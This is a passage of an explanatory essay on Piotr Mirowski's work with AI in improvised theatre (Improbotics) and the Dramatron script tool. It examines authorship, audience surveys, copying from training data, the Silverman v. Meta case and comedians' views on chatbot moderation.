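# Piotr Mirowski on authorship, creative labour and AI as a tool for artists

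## Mirowski's position and his theatre work with AI

Piotr Mirowski is a computer scientist, actor and improviser who has put AI programs on stage beside human performers since 2016. He comes from Poland, grew up mostly in France, studied computer science in Toulouse and received a doctorate from New York University in 2011. A conference biography, Applied ML Days' *Piotr Mirowski*, lists jobs at Schlumberger, an epilepsy centre, Bell Labs and Microsoft's search engine Bing before he joined DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. There he has worked on navigation, weather forecasting and writing tools for artists, including Dramatron for scripts and Fabula for stories. He also trained part-time as an actor at the London School of Dramatic Art. With Kory Mathewson, a Canadian AI researcher and improviser, he founded the theatre company Improbotics, which is separate from his work for Google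 and is funded by ticket sales and occasional corporate workshops, according to Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence Improvisation*. Sources differ on his present affiliation. His page on Google's research site, *Piotr Mirowski*, lists him as a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, and the June 2026 paper on Fabula also lists Google DeepMind. In an August 2026 interview, *The promise and perils of AI in theatre*, Reuters introduces him as a visiting researcher at Goldsmiths, University of London. Visiting researchers often have a job elsewhere, so the Goldsmiths title is not evidence that he has left Google.

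The programs Mirowski puts on stage are language models. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It writes by assigning a probability to each word that might follow the text so far, picking one partly at random, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The same request can therefore produce different text each time. A language model can serve as a creativity support tool, which is software meant to help a person make creative work while the person decides what to keep. It can also produce finished text that nobody has chosen, and most of what Mirowski says about art and AI concerns the difference between these two uses.

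That gap became a public dispute in 2023, when AI text and image generators reached a mass audience and American screenwriters went on strike. In *The Theater Stage as Laboratory*, a review of live comedy with AI, Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson (2025) say that fear of replacement now drives the debate, along with anger that companies trained their systems on artists' work without consent.

### Augmentation against replacement

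Alice Barale, who teaches aesthetics at the University of Milan, interviewed Mirowski for *Fabula* (Mirowski and Barale, 2025), which went online in April 2026. She asked whether Fabula could replace human storytellers. He replied that anyone who builds AI tools faces a tension between "a logic of replacement and a logic of augmentation or support", that is, between AI that takes a person's place and AI that helps their creative process. He put himself "definitely in the camp of trying to support and help".

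Mirowski told Reuters that AI should be "an enabler" for things that an artist could not do without it. A program that only does an artist's usual work faster would not meet that standard. In his view, the people who put AI to use decide whether it serves as a tool or takes someone's place, and everyone shares responsibility for that choice.

Mirowski is confident that artists will keep their place because audiences come for human contact. In July 2025 he told *IN CONVERSATION WITH*, an interview series on the theatre site Youngish Perspective, that it is a fallacy to think "creative labour can be automated". He credits the poet and programmer Allison Parrish with naming the fallacy. He argued that people go to the Edinburgh festival to meet vulnerable human beings and their lived experience, and that no advance in technology can automate that. Two years earlier, in *Yes-anding AI*, he had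 given Greenberg a different reason, which was that AI tools are "mediocre by design" because training pulls them towards the most likely output and therefore towards cliché.

The second reason applies to the models of 2023 and may not hold for better ones. The first is more durable because it does not depend on the quality of the text, but it applies to fewer kinds of work. It suits a solo show in which the audience sees the author's effort. It is much weaker for a soap opera or an advertisement, where viewers rarely know who wrote the lines and a producer may be happy with cheaper ones, so writers can still lose work even if people continue to want human art.

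### Why a language model on stage

Mirowski brought a language model into the theatre because of a problem in acting technique. Improvisers make up scenes as they go and try to say the first thing that comes to mind. Children do this easily, but adults, he told Reuters, edit and censor themselves, and think a line is silly before they have said it. At the time he was working on programs that predicted the next word, and he noticed that they did so without hesitation. So he built a language model from scratch and improvised with it.

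Mirowski called his AI improv partner A.L.Ex, for Artificial Language Experiment, and trained it on the subtitles of more than 100,000 films, according to The New York Times' *A Robot Walks Into a Bar. But Can It Do Comedy?* (2018). At the first show, in July 2016, the speech recognition crashed and he had to invent a reason for his partner's silence. Two years later he still compared A.L.Ex to a "completely drunk comedian", funny by accident. It gave improvisers an added challenge. Mirowski told the newspaper that improvisation is a kind of mental tightrope walking, and that "the robot is kind of making the tightrope longer".

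Mirowski draws only a limited comparison between improvisers and language models, and in one respect the two have become less alike. He told A Youngish Perspective that when Improbotics moved to commercial chatbots in 2023, the suggestions became blander because technology companies had trained the chatbots to be honest, helpful and harmless. Such training is one form of moderation, the training and filters that make a language model refuse or soften certain content. The attraction of the earlier models had been their lack of self-censorship, and the companies' training introduced something like self-censorship.

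The newer models also produced more sensible lines. Branch, Mirowski and colleagues (2024) recall in *Designing and Evaluating Dialogue LLMs for Co-Creative Improvised Theatre* that much of the old humour came from watching actors wrestle with nonsense, and sensible lines seemed to remove it. Some in the company argued that better models would make duller comedy, while others expected a new kind of interest once the machine was no longer the butt of the joke. The company responded by writing new stage games.

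### One scene, step by step

Improbotics played a game called "Meet the Parents" at the 2023 Edinburgh Festival Fringe. As Branch and colleagues describe it, an actor whom the company calls the Cyborg plays someone's new partner on a first visit to the family, and takes every line from the AI.

A microphone at the front of the stage picks up the dialogue, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. The software cannot identify the speakers or detect what is happening on stage, so an operator types in the characters' names and whatever else the model needs. In rehearsal the company found that this took too much typing to keep up with a scene, so it added buttons labelled "more snarky", "more punny" and "getting therapy". Each prompt combines a standing description of the situation, the dialogue so far and an instruction to write several possible replies for a given character. Much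 of the comedy is already in the standing description. For a scene at a couples' therapist, the company's prompt asked for irreverent wit and comically bad advice.

In 2023, three language models, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, received these prompts at the same time and produced a continuous stream of lines. A third person, the curator, watched the stream on a tablet and tapped the line to use, without knowing which model had written it. Text-to-speech software read that line into the Cyborg's earpiece over a radio link. The Cyborg picked a gap in the conversation and spoke the line, choosing the tone and gesture. Everyone else on stage had to treat it as something this character would say.

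In one such scene, a man named Paul brought the Cyborg home to meet his mother, and the audience suggested ketchup soup. The Cyborg called it "warming, comforting, and perfect for a cozy night in", and later remarked, "I can already tell where Paul gets his hospitality from." The lines are polite and rather flat as text. Any humour comes from an actor saying them with conviction over the soup and the mother having to accept the compliment.

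The format meets Mirowski's own test of an enabler. He told A Youngish Perspective that actors with an earpiece enjoyed starting a sentence without knowing how it would end, which is hard to arrange by other means. But lines arrived late, and curators had to listen to the scene while reading a moving list. Branch and colleagues concede that they did not always pick the best line on offer. In 2024 the company replaced the earpiece with augmented-reality glasses that display several lines, so the Cyborg now chooses. In *Why a DeepMind AI researcher thinks there's a connection between business and improv theater*, Mirowski told Confino (2025) that the model generates answers all the time and "it's up to you to choose the best one".

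### Who authors the scene

In their 2025 review, Mirowski and colleagues compare adding a curator to setting up a "writer's room". They count "two levels of human interpretation": the curator interprets the model's output by selecting from it, and the Cyborg interprets the selected line by performing it. One could add the operator and whoever wrote the standing prompt, since they influence what the model generates. Mirowski and colleagues write that, after automatic filtering and screening by the operators, the company "takes responsibility and ownership for the content of the shows".

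Whether people author the scene depends on what authorship means. They author all of it if the author is whoever could have stopped a line or whoever answers for it afterwards, but not if the author is whoever came up with the words. The words come from a model trained on text by writers whom nobody on stage can name. Actors are partly used to this, since they perform other people's words every night, but a playwright gets a credit and usually a fee.

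The company has considered those absent writers mostly in connection with images, which it also generates live. In *Visual theatrical improvisation alongside Artificial Intelligence image generators*, Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson argue that the pictures only prompt a performance, that nobody distributes them afterwards, and that the practice resembles the use of book or music extracts in other improvised shows. This argument covers the circulation of copies but not consent to training, as the three partly concede when they imagine a show that uses only models trained on licensed work by paid artists.

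The review's account of humans being in charge comes from three people who run the company, so the performers' anonymous comments are a useful check. Branch and colleagues collected 21 replies from actors over the 2023 run. One actor thought that A.L.Ex's lines had been good but "made excellent by the performance", as one would expect from the review. Another found that the AI pushed them to take more risks. A third called the long scene "a bit of a slog". The most telling reply came from an actor who had played the Cyborg and could tell that the story needed one more piece of information to end well. The model never supplied it and the actor was not free to, which left them feeling "frustrated and helpless". Keeping humans in control of the scene as a whole had taken away the control this actor would normally have as an improviser. The glasses restore some of it by letting the actor choose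 among the model's lines, but the actor has to read them while trying to keep eye contact with a partner.

### The 2023 audience survey

Mirowski often cites a finding about audiences. He told Reuters that after the 2023 show, audiences felt more enthusiastic about AI as a tool for human creativity and less positive about AI as a storyteller by itself. He called this "encouraging as technologists and reassuring as artists".

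It rests on limited data. Branch and colleagues played 26 performances to more than 1,750 people and invited them, before and after each show, to scan a code and fill in an online questionnaire. They received 150 replies, from fewer than one spectator in eleven. All 150 answered the first five questions, and an average of 109 answered each of the rest. The researchers collected no data on age, gender or occupation.

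The finding comes from a single question, which asked how people felt "after watching the show" and let them choose one answer. They could say they were more optimistic about robots as creative storytellers, less optimistic about them, more excited about using AI tools for creativity, less interested in using them, or something else. Of those who answered, 37% chose excitement about tools and 16% chose optimism about robot storytellers. If about 109 people replied, that is about 40 people and 17 people respectively.

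This does not fully support what Mirowski told Reuters. Each person could tick only one box, so nobody could report feeling more positive about the tool but less positive about the storyteller. The 16% are people who grew more optimistic about robot storytellers, and the figure does not show how many grew less optimistic. Branch and colleagues write at one point of a "majority" more excited about AI as a creative partner, but the figure was 37%. They also compare feelings before and after the show, though the question was asked only once, afterwards. To their credit, they state that they offer the results for discussion and make no statistically significant claims.

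There are also reasons to expect a friendly answer. Curiosity about robots and AI was the most common reason people gave for buying a ticket, well ahead of a love of improvised comedy. The cast told them at the start that the AI was there to assist the improvisers, and they then watched it struggle. On a scale to 100, respondents gave it an average of 33 for natural communication and 76 for being "ignorant of the scenes". After seeing skilled actors rescue a weak storyteller, the audience may well think better of tools than of robot storytellers, and might judge differently after seeing a stronger model. The survey can show what willing respondents thought of this company's show. The researchers would have had to ask the same people the same question beforehand to learn whether the show changed anyone's mind, and to ask people who stayed away to learn about the public.

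Branch and colleagues quote some of the written answers about what people liked best. One person mentioned the interaction between robot and human, and another mentioned being somewhat unsure which parts had come from the machines and which from the people.

### "Artificial Reality" and the people who run the AI

Curiosity about AI had drawn audiences, but in 2026 Mirowski told Reuters that the novelty was wearing off and tiredness was setting in. He said the company had therefore made a show about its own worries. "Artificial Reality", which it took to Edinburgh that August, is a parody of reality television in which the audience votes contestants out and an AI version of the contestant or an AI celebrity replaces them. The official Edinburgh Festival Fringe listing, *Improbotics Presents*, gives budget cuts as the reason for the replacements and advertises deep fakes (AI-made likenesses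 of real people), generated video and glasses that feed an actor lines from a chatbot.

Mirowski said that the company deliberately involves as many people as it can in its satire on replacing performers. It then had 11 people, and a full-time person was joining to operate the AI. Four professional actors, comedians and designers wrote the show in a writers' room, without using AI for its structure. Komedia (2026), the Brighton venue that staged the première in May, names the four as Alex Newson, Jillian Ellis, Kelsey Yuhara and Kimane Juneau, and says that the whole cast then workshopped the piece. The venue's interview also lists eleven people who made the show, including Mirowski and Boyd Branch, who develop the technology. Mirowski's figure may therefore refer to the whole company and not the number of actors on stage. Bush (2026), reviewing the show in Edinburgh for *Fringe Review*,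 described a "small cast".

"For us, adding AI means adding a human," Mirowski told Reuters. "For us" is an important qualification. At least in this format, somebody has to prompt the AI and somebody has to choose from its output, but those tasks don't require an extra person, and Improbotics has staffed them in different ways. The act began in 2016 with one man and one robot. During the 2023 run, an actor complained that in a small cast, anyone who was not in the scene had to pick lines on the tablet and could no longer stand aside and think about the story. The AI had added work for the existing cast. With the glasses used in 2024, the Cyborg also took on the curator's job. Improbotics chose to hire a full-time operator in 2026, but a company with a tighter budget or less conviction could use the same software without one. The new job is also technical, and does not replace a writer's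 job lost elsewhere.

The extra hands did not guarantee a better show. Bush gave it two stars, enjoyed the glasses mainly because they were so slow, and reported that much of the technology did not seem to work. Bush's conclusion that AI is not coming to steal anyone's job is a good joke, but one troubled performance is poor evidence for it.

Mirowski told Reuters that he was "extremely concerned about the way AI is used and deployed". He thinks that the energy used by AI at its present scale across all industries can add to the threat of climate change, and that people should use AI intentionally and only when they need it. He expects one theatre production's share to be negligible, which is plausible, though he gave no figure. Speaking for many in the company, he also listed worries about human cognition, radicalisation and jobs in the creative industries. In its interview with Komedia,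 the company mentioned a trade-off between productivity and "cognitive depletion and deskilling". Deskilling means losing a skill, or never gaining it, because a machine does the work.

Mirowski's position on jobs depends on his claim that the people who deploy AI decide what it becomes. At Improbotics, those people are largely the actors who perform with it. They design the games together, and he says this gives them "a sense of agency and ownership of the process". At a film studio or broadcaster, the person who deploys AI is more often the writers' employer, so by the same principle the employer decides whether it becomes a tool for writers or a replacement for them.

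## Dramatron and the authorship of co-written scripts

Who wrote a line, and whether any of it came from someone else, matters more in a script than in improvisation, because a script stays on paper under somebody's name and a producer can buy it. Mirowski ran into both questions with Dramatron, a tool that drafts plays and screenplays together with a writer. *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2022) first described it in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mirowski and colleagues presented the published version at a human-computer interaction conference in Hamburg in April 2023.

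### From log line to dialogue

Language models of that time could write a convincing page but could not keep a whole play coherent. Dramatron ran on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that could take in only about 1,500 words at once, so by the fourth scene of a play, the first would have dropped out of its input. Mirowski and colleagues worked around this limit with prompt chaining. They split one large request into several small ones and fed the results of the early requests into the later ones.

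Suppose a writer starts with this log line, a one- or two-sentence summary of a story: "A lighthouse keeper who is afraid of the dark must keep the lamp burning on the night an engineer comes to switch it off for good." Dramatron puts it after a few examples of log lines with titles, and the model continues the pattern with a title, perhaps "The Last Bulb". Another prompt, also using the log line, produces the characters: Agnes, who sleeps with every light on, and Tom, an engineer who wants to be home by nine. From the log line and the characters, the model then writes the plot as a list of scenes, each with a place and a short summary. In one scene, Tom reaches the lamp room and finds that Agnes has hidden the key. The model next describes the lamp room. Finally, it writes the dialogue one scene at a time, from a prompt that contains the place, the people present and the scene's summary.

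The plot summary keeps the story coherent, so the model can write the fourth scene without having the dialogue of the first. But details that appear only in dialogue get lost. If Agnes mentions in scene two that she cannot swim, and nobody adds this to the plot summary, the model may well have her dive into the sea in scene four.

In practice, human control meant that at each level the writer could edit the text by hand, ask for a new version or have the model continue. Changes at the higher levels affect more of the script. If she makes Tom the keeper's son in the list of characters, all the plot and dialogue generated afterwards can become a family quarrel, whereas correcting a line of dialogue changes only that line. She can therefore control much of the story with a few dozen words near the top, but controlling the wording, which is most of what ends up on the page, still takes line-by-line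 work.

Dramatron lets writers control the script but doesn't require them to. A writer who accepts the first result at every level gets a draft from a single sentence.

Current models can take in an entire screenplay, so the technical problem has gone, but working by levels still suits the way many writers use AI. Tang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Screenwriters' Practices, Attitudes, and Future Expectations in Human-AI Co-Creation*, interviewed 23 screenwriters and found that they commonly used AI for story structure and plot, screenplay text, goals and ideas, and dialogue. A writer who uses a chatbot for the plot but writes the dialogue alone has made the same kind of choice that Dramatron offered.

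### The study with fifteen professionals

Mirowski and colleagues had 15 theatre and film professionals write with Dramatron in two-hour sessions and interviewed them about it. Thirteen also answered a survey, but in a group that small, one person's answer changes a percentage by almost eight points, so the interviews are the better evidence.

The professionals liked working on the arc of a story before its dialogue, and they saw the output as raw material to rewrite. The Express Tribune's *DeepMind creates AI tool that generates rough film, stage scripts* lists the uses they suggested, including building a fictional world and trying out a different character or turn of plot. But they found gaps in the logic, a lack of common sense, hardly any subtext, and characters who often acted without a reason. They also noticed biases in how the model portrayed people.

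These complaints bear on authorship because a writer who has to supply the motives and subtext is doing much of what people mean by writing a play, even if she keeps many of the model's sentences. But her share is large here partly because Chinchilla was weak. A better model would supply plausible motives too, and her contribution could shrink to choosing among them, even with the same editing controls. Those controls alone cannot guarantee that a person remains the author in any strong sense.

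Two hours also gave participants time to explore the tool, but not to finish a script with it. They had no employer demanding a cheaper draft on a tight deadline, and the researchers who ran the study had built the tool. The researchers learned how experienced writers react to such a program when they first use it and are free to discard everything.

### "Plays by Bots"

Rapid Fire Theatre, an improv company in Edmonton, Canada, staged the scripts for a paying audience at the city's fringe festival in August 2022 under the title "Plays by Bots". Mathewson was a member of the company. Mirowski and colleagues count five staged scripts. The Express Tribune reported four, and said a playwright had heavily edited and rewritten them before they were staged.

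The actors opened sealed envelopes on stage and performed a script they had never seen. They kept largely to the script until it stopped, about half-way through the play, and then improvised the rest, including the ending.

Nicholls (2022), in *Oh no! Bots have invaded theatre and they can do it*, reviewed "The Man at the Bar", set in a dive bar with a lounge singer and a wealthy customer. The wife in the story announces, "I have a new hat…. I look beautiful in it." The line is a fair example of dialogue without subtext, since she says exactly what she means. Nicholls found the flatness funny because it suited the cast's deadpan style. She was surprised that the play was also coherent and created a world, which prompt chaining was meant to achieve. In the other review that Mirowski and colleagues quote, the reviewer went further and declared that AI could write a hit fringe play, but gave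 much of the credit to a performer who continued in Dramatron's voice after the script ended.

Both critics enjoyed the show, but that is weak evidence that the scripts were good in themselves. Joe Vanderhelm, who produces the show, described the first script to Taproot Edmonton, a local news outlet (*Rapid Fire uses AI for Fringe show but also warns audience*, 2025). A man talks to a bowl of soup for three scenes, his wife leaves him, and in the last scene the soup answers. "It's terrible," Vanderhelm said. He did not want an improved version, because "better, in this case, is actually going to be worse". Matt Schuurman, the company's executive director, had seen this happen in 2023, when the scripts were safer and got fewer laughs but still weren't good theatre. Improbotics had the same trouble when its models' output became more sensible.

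In *Towards an Authorial Leverage Evaluation Framework for Expressive Benefits* (2023), a short paper with Mathewson and Mirowski as joint last authors, Chen, Morgan and colleagues aptly call the program the "straight man" in this kind of comedy, the partner whose stiffness sets up the other's jokes. They point out that such material is funny in its setting but would not be by the standards people apply to human comedians. Audiences seem to have noticed where the comedy came from. A spectator's comment on the Edmonton Fringe page for *PLAYS BY BOTS* (2025) praises the later part of the evening, when the cast "truly shone".

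The cast list on Rapid Fire Theatre's *PLAYS BY BOTS* page gives the program the writing credit: "Playwright: Dramatron, the playwriting AI". The credit is partly a joke and partly a disclosure, and by 2025 it was close to accurate. Vanderhelm took three words from a random word generator, had ChatGPT turn them into a synopsis, shortened it and gave it to Dramatron, which wrote half a script. In Taproot Edmonton's account, the shortened synopsis was his only contribution to the text. He used the same tool as the 15 professionals but left most of its controls unused.

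Vanderhelm opened each performance with a speech about artists' fears for their jobs, and assured the audience that this bot was no threat to anyone. He was confident of this because the scripts were so bad. Yet the show adapts an older improv format called "blaff", in which a human playwright writes the half-script. In that narrow sense, Dramatron had already taken a person's place, in a friendly company that included one of its developers.

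In 2026 the company replaced Dramatron with human writers. The festival listing, Edmonton Fringe's *PLAYS BY [BLANKS]* (2026), says that Dramatron "has been unplugged" and that the audience now picks one of three scripts by "an everyday person". Two seven-year-olds wrote one of them. A returning spectator missed the absurdity of the old AI writing but thought that the actors had more to work with. Salomons, another regular, writes in the blog post *drama tron* that the director told the audience that elevating AI was no longer very funny. That is one spectator's recollection, and the listing carries only three comments, all from people who liked the show. Still, the episode fits Mirowski's belief that audiences want human work, provided they know who wrote what they are watching, because the show's premise was the writer's identity.

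### Copied text and who has to find it

Mirowski and colleagues discuss biased or offensive output, copyright infringement and damage to creative economies as risks of their own tool. They fear that automatic script-writing could discourage people from becoming playwrights. In response, they build for co-creativity, in which a work comes out of an exchange between person and machine, and leave responsibility with the person. Writers are therefore responsible for any plagiarism in the script, which they may not welcome.

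Training adjusts a language model to give a high probability to the words that actually came next in its training text. The model then writes by choosing at random among likely next words, and does not normally paste from a stored library of scripts. Most sentences have many plausible continuations, so the random choice produces something new. But a famous speech may occur in the training text hundreds of times with the same wording. The model can then give almost all the probability to a single word at each step and reproduce the whole speech. Stereotypes have a related origin. If most of the nurses in the training text are women, the model is more likely to write a nurse as a woman.

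Dramatron's chain of prompts can lead the model towards such a passage. A log line about a farm boy who joins a rebellion against a galactic empire makes "Star Wars" a very likely title. Mirowski and colleagues rewrote their title prompt "to avoid plagiarism" by asking for original titles. This makes a copied title less likely, but it does not remove anything the model has learned.

ETCentric's *DeepMind Tool Provides AI-Powered Screenplay Assistance* reports DeepMind's warning that the tool can "output fragments of text that were used to train the language model". It also passes on the advice that the human co-writer search for strings of words from the draft to find any such fragments that still get through.

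If Agnes the lighthouse keeper says that she has always depended on the kindness of strangers, most playwrights will recognise the line as Tennessee Williams's, and the rest can find its source in seconds. A line from an obscure play is harder to trace, because the text may be in a book that no search engine covers or on a web page that has since disappeared. Finding no match is therefore weak evidence that the line is original. Searching for exact words also misses a speech with a few words changed, and it cannot find a borrowed plot.

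DeepMind was much better placed to check for copying than a writer was. It had assembled the training text, which it did not release, and could have compared each draft with it automatically. That check would also miss a borrowed plot, but it would catch word-for-word copying, which a writer has no reliable way to detect.

It is unreasonable to make the playwright the only safeguard against copying when the developer has the evidence. There is some reason to leave the duty with her, since writers already answer for the originality of what they sell, and people also repeat things they have forgotten reading. But a playwright has some idea of what she has read, whereas with Dramatron she would be vouching for text derived from millions of documents that she has never seen and cannot inspect. The principle that the human stays responsible protects her standing as the author, but it also leaves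 her with the blame for copying she could not have detected. She can reasonably be expected to look up lines that seem too good, and to tell a producer that she used the tool so that the producer can decide whether to check further.

### Authorial leverage

Chen and colleagues approach the writer's side of the bargain from another direction, by asking how much a tool gives back for the work that goes into using it. They adapt a measure called authorial leverage, which Chen, Nelson and Mateas had introduced in 2009 for software that steers interactive stories. In the 2023 version it is a ratio:

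authorial leverage = audience experience ÷ authorial effort

Audience experience here includes the experience the author intended the audience to have. Effort covers everything the author has to put into adopting and using the tool. In the older version, the numerator was quality × variations × control, where variations is the number of different stories the system can produce.

An invented example shows that the two formulas for leverage can give opposite results. A playwright spends 20 hours on a script that audiences rate at 80 out of 100, for a leverage of 4. With an AI tool she spends 5 hours and the rating drops to 60, but her leverage triples to 12. The older formula also counts control and variations. If variations stay the same and her control falls from full (1) to a quarter (0.25), her leverage with the tool is only 3, lower than without it. The newer ratio is simpler but has no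 separate term for control, which Mirowski cares about most. Chen and colleagues partly make up for this by adding the writer's agency to the risks listed for Dramatron. They ask whether writers hand over part of their thinking to the machine or use it to be "challenged, stimulated and inspired".

The paper proposes a way of evaluating tools but reports no measurements. Anyone using the method would have to decide how to score an audience's experience, and whether an hour of sorting through bad suggestions counts the same as an hour of writing. The method could still be useful for comparing two versions of Dramatron with the same writers and the same audience.

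The ratio of the audience's experience to the playwright's effort cannot show who deserves credit, because credit depends on where the work came from and the only contribution the ratio counts is the named author's. A playwright who copied someone else's successful play would score very highly. The actors who improvised half of "The Man at the Bar" improve the audience's experience without adding to the playwright's effort, and so do the unnamed writers whose work is in the training data.

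## Twenty comedians on ownership, copying and moderation

Stand-up comedians usually write what they perform, and their published material may already be in a language model's training text. They may therefore be both users of the technology and sources for it. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues asked twenty professional comedians about both roles.

### The workshops

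Ten comedians attended a workshop at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and ten more joined three smaller workshops online. All twenty already used AI in their work. Each received £300 for a three-hour session. They first spent about 45 minutes alone with a chatbot, trying to get material they would be comfortable presenting as comedy, though nobody had to finish anything. Then they filled in questionnaires and talked for an hour in a focus group led by the researchers. The Edinburgh group used ChatGPT-3.5. The online groups used their own accounts with ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 or Google's Bard. Between them, the comedians wrote in seven languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Swedish.

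Mirowski and colleagues looked for comedians who advertised their use of AI or discussed it in their shows, and they acknowledge that such people probably judge it more kindly than comedians in general. The researchers also had an interest in AI, since all four worked at Google DeepMind, and Mirowski and Mathewson perform with it. Some participants asked whether the researchers were on the side of the AI or of the comedians. The researchers answered that they wanted to build tools useful to artists, and wanted the industry to listen to criticism and change.

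Most of these comedians thought the chatbots failed as creativity support tools, even though people in such a friendly setting might be less critical of their hosts. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist".

The researchers' questions may have biased the answers in the opposite direction. They expected complaints about stereotypes, blandness, censorship and missing context, asked the focus groups about these subjects, and concede that leading questions could have this effect. The discussions are therefore a good record of what comedians think about moderation when asked, but a poor guide to how often it bothers them at work.

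The models are also three years old, and today's are far stronger. The researchers note that even in 2023, a chain of prompts like Dramatron's might have produced better material. The verdict on the jokes is probably out of date, but better jokes would not resolve the objections about consent and about who decides what a comedian may write.

### Scoring the chatbots

The researchers used the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire that gives a tool a score out of 100. Cherry and Latulipe designed it because speed and error counts are poor measures of how well software helps someone write a story (*Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index*, 2014). It has six dimensions: exploration of ideas, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, results worth the effort, and collaboration with other people. For each dimension, the comedians rated two statements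 from 1 to 10, such as "I enjoyed using the system or tool". The two ratings are added to give a subtotal of up to 20.

People want different things from a tool, so the questionnaire also sets each dimension against every other, which makes 15 pairs. In each pair, the comedian picks the one that matters more when writing comedy. The number of times she picks a dimension, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight:

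Creativity Support Index = (sum over the six dimensions of subtotal × times chosen) ÷ 3

The weights always add up to 15. With the highest subtotal everywhere, the sum is 15 × 20 = 300, and dividing by three brings it to 100. An invented comedian might answer as follows:

| Dimension | Subtotal | Times chosen | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Results worth effort | 9 | 4 | 36 |
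| Exploration | 14 | 3 | 42 |
| Enjoyment | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Immersion | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Collaboration | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 158 |

Her score is 158 ÷ 3, or about 53. She had fun with the chatbot, but fun matters less to her than expressing herself. A second comedian who gave the same ratings but picked enjoyment five times, exploration four, immersion three, results twice and expressiveness once would score 62. The weighting also limits the effect of the statements about collaborating with other people, which made little sense here because each comedian wrote alone. Those statements don't affect the score if a comedian never picks collaboration.

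The twenty comedians gave an average score of 54.6. Cherry and Latulipe suggest reading the index like school grades, with an A above 90 and an F below 50. Mirowski and colleagues call their result mediocre. Dividing the index by ten gives the average weighted rating, about 5.5, which is the middle of a scale from 1 to 10. Opinions varied a good deal. With a standard deviation of 18.1, scores in the high thirties or low seventies would not be unusual.

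The average score was 50 in August and 60 in December, and the researchers do not treat the rise as significant. With ten people in each group and widely spread scores, the difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 10. The people, the models and the setting had also changed. Cherry and Latulipe advise comparing scores only when a single thing differs, whether the tool, the task or the users' expertise. By that rule, the chatbots' 54.6 is not comparable to the 87.7 that 16 novices gave Google Docs for writing a short story together.

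Improvisers, actors, directors and dancers scored the chatbots higher than full-time stand-ups did, and so did people who had already performed AI-written material. These groups are small, but the pattern is plausible because a stand-up needs good lines, whereas an improviser can rescue a flat one by how she plays it, as the cast of Improbotics does.

In a separate questionnaire, most of the comedians said they had enjoyed writing with the chatbot, but most felt no pride in the material and most did not find it unique. In the focus groups, they described using chatbots to write first drafts and structure sketches, and supplying the humour themselves. One said the only funny thing in the result was the joke they had typed into the prompt.

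### Who owns the output and who supplied the input

Most participants cared little about who owned what they had written with a chatbot. One said it wouldn't matter if somebody took the jokes, because most were not good enough. Another felt little ownership because nothing was finished, and expected to feel more after polishing the text. Neither gave up a claim to good, finished material, and a comedian who got five strong minutes out of a better model would have good reason to ask who owned them.

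Many were much less relaxed about the training text. One thought it unethical that anyone could now ask a chatbot to write in the style of Sarah Silverman, an American comedian who had spent years honing her voice. Another believed companies had trained too heavily on copyrighted work, but admitted the models would work less well without it. Others wanted paid licences, and one pointed out that the music industry already tracks licences.

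A comedian can consistently care little about owning a draft made with AI and a lot about the work the AI was trained on, because the two issues involve different people. Ownership of the draft concerns her and anyone who might use it after her, while consent to training concerns a company and the people whose work it used. Those people have the same complaint whether she performs the draft or throws it away.

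Copying is a separate question from consent to training, because it concerns a particular line and an earlier writer. Even if a company paid every comedian in its training data for a licence, the model might still reproduce one comedian's joke for another, who performs it in good faith. The first comedian would then have a grievance despite having agreed to the training. Conversely, a model trained without anyone's permission can write a new line. The person who performs it has copied no one, but the objection to the training still stands.

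One participant feared copying someone by accident, since they could not tell whether somebody had already written something similar. Deliberate copying has also become easier. In October 2026 the comedian George Brett Olson accused the makers of Tiffany Sloan, an AI-generated woman on Instagram, of taking his jokes and movements from a video of his stand-up, according to The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker*. In November Instagram's owner, Meta, announced a program against such theft but could not guarantee that it would work, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta finally gets around to introducing new tools* (2026).

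Licensing would not satisfy everyone in the focus groups. One participant complained that the training data held too few Black voices for a model to write a convincing Black character. Another asked whether a model should be able to replicate a Black comedian's voice at all, or whether that was cultural appropriation. A comedian can license her own sets, but no single person can grant or refuse a license for a whole community's way of speaking.

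### The Silverman lawsuit

Silverman is one of thirteen authors suing Meta for training its Llama models on their books without permission. In June 2025 the judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled that the training was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some uses without the owner's consent. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a page on a site that follows copyright suits against AI companies, he found Meta's use highly transformative, meaning roughly that it served a new purpose. The authors therefore had to win decisively on harm to the market for their books, and they had no evidence of any.

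Other authors might do better with stronger evidence. But the kind of harm the comedians described would be hard to document, because someone who asks a chatbot for jokes in Silverman's style leaves no record of the book they might have bought instead.

In June 2026 the thirteen asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that courts had already ruled differently on the question, as Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports. Their case also continues over how Meta got the books. They allege that Meta torrented them from LibGen, an online library of pirated works. People who download a file by torrenting often pass pieces of it on to others. In October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who had decided to download or torrent such collections, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to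 download LibGen* (2026). The first trial over pirated books is due to start on 3 May 2027, but the plaintiff is a media company, Entrepreneur Media, not Silverman, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

Even a final victory for Meta would settle only what American law requires. The participant who called the training unethical was not making a legal claim. Mirowski and colleagues say they do not attempt a legal evaluation, and they describe their paper as exploring outside views without endorsing any of them.

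### Moderation as editing

One comedian said that writers usually try something, find it weak, offensive or unfair to somebody, and change it, but that the chatbots started doing this before the writer had a chance to explore. Another argued that writers moderate themselves anyway, because they won't use a bad line. Participants reported trouble with sexual material, dark humour and offensive jokes, which make up a good part of live comedy.

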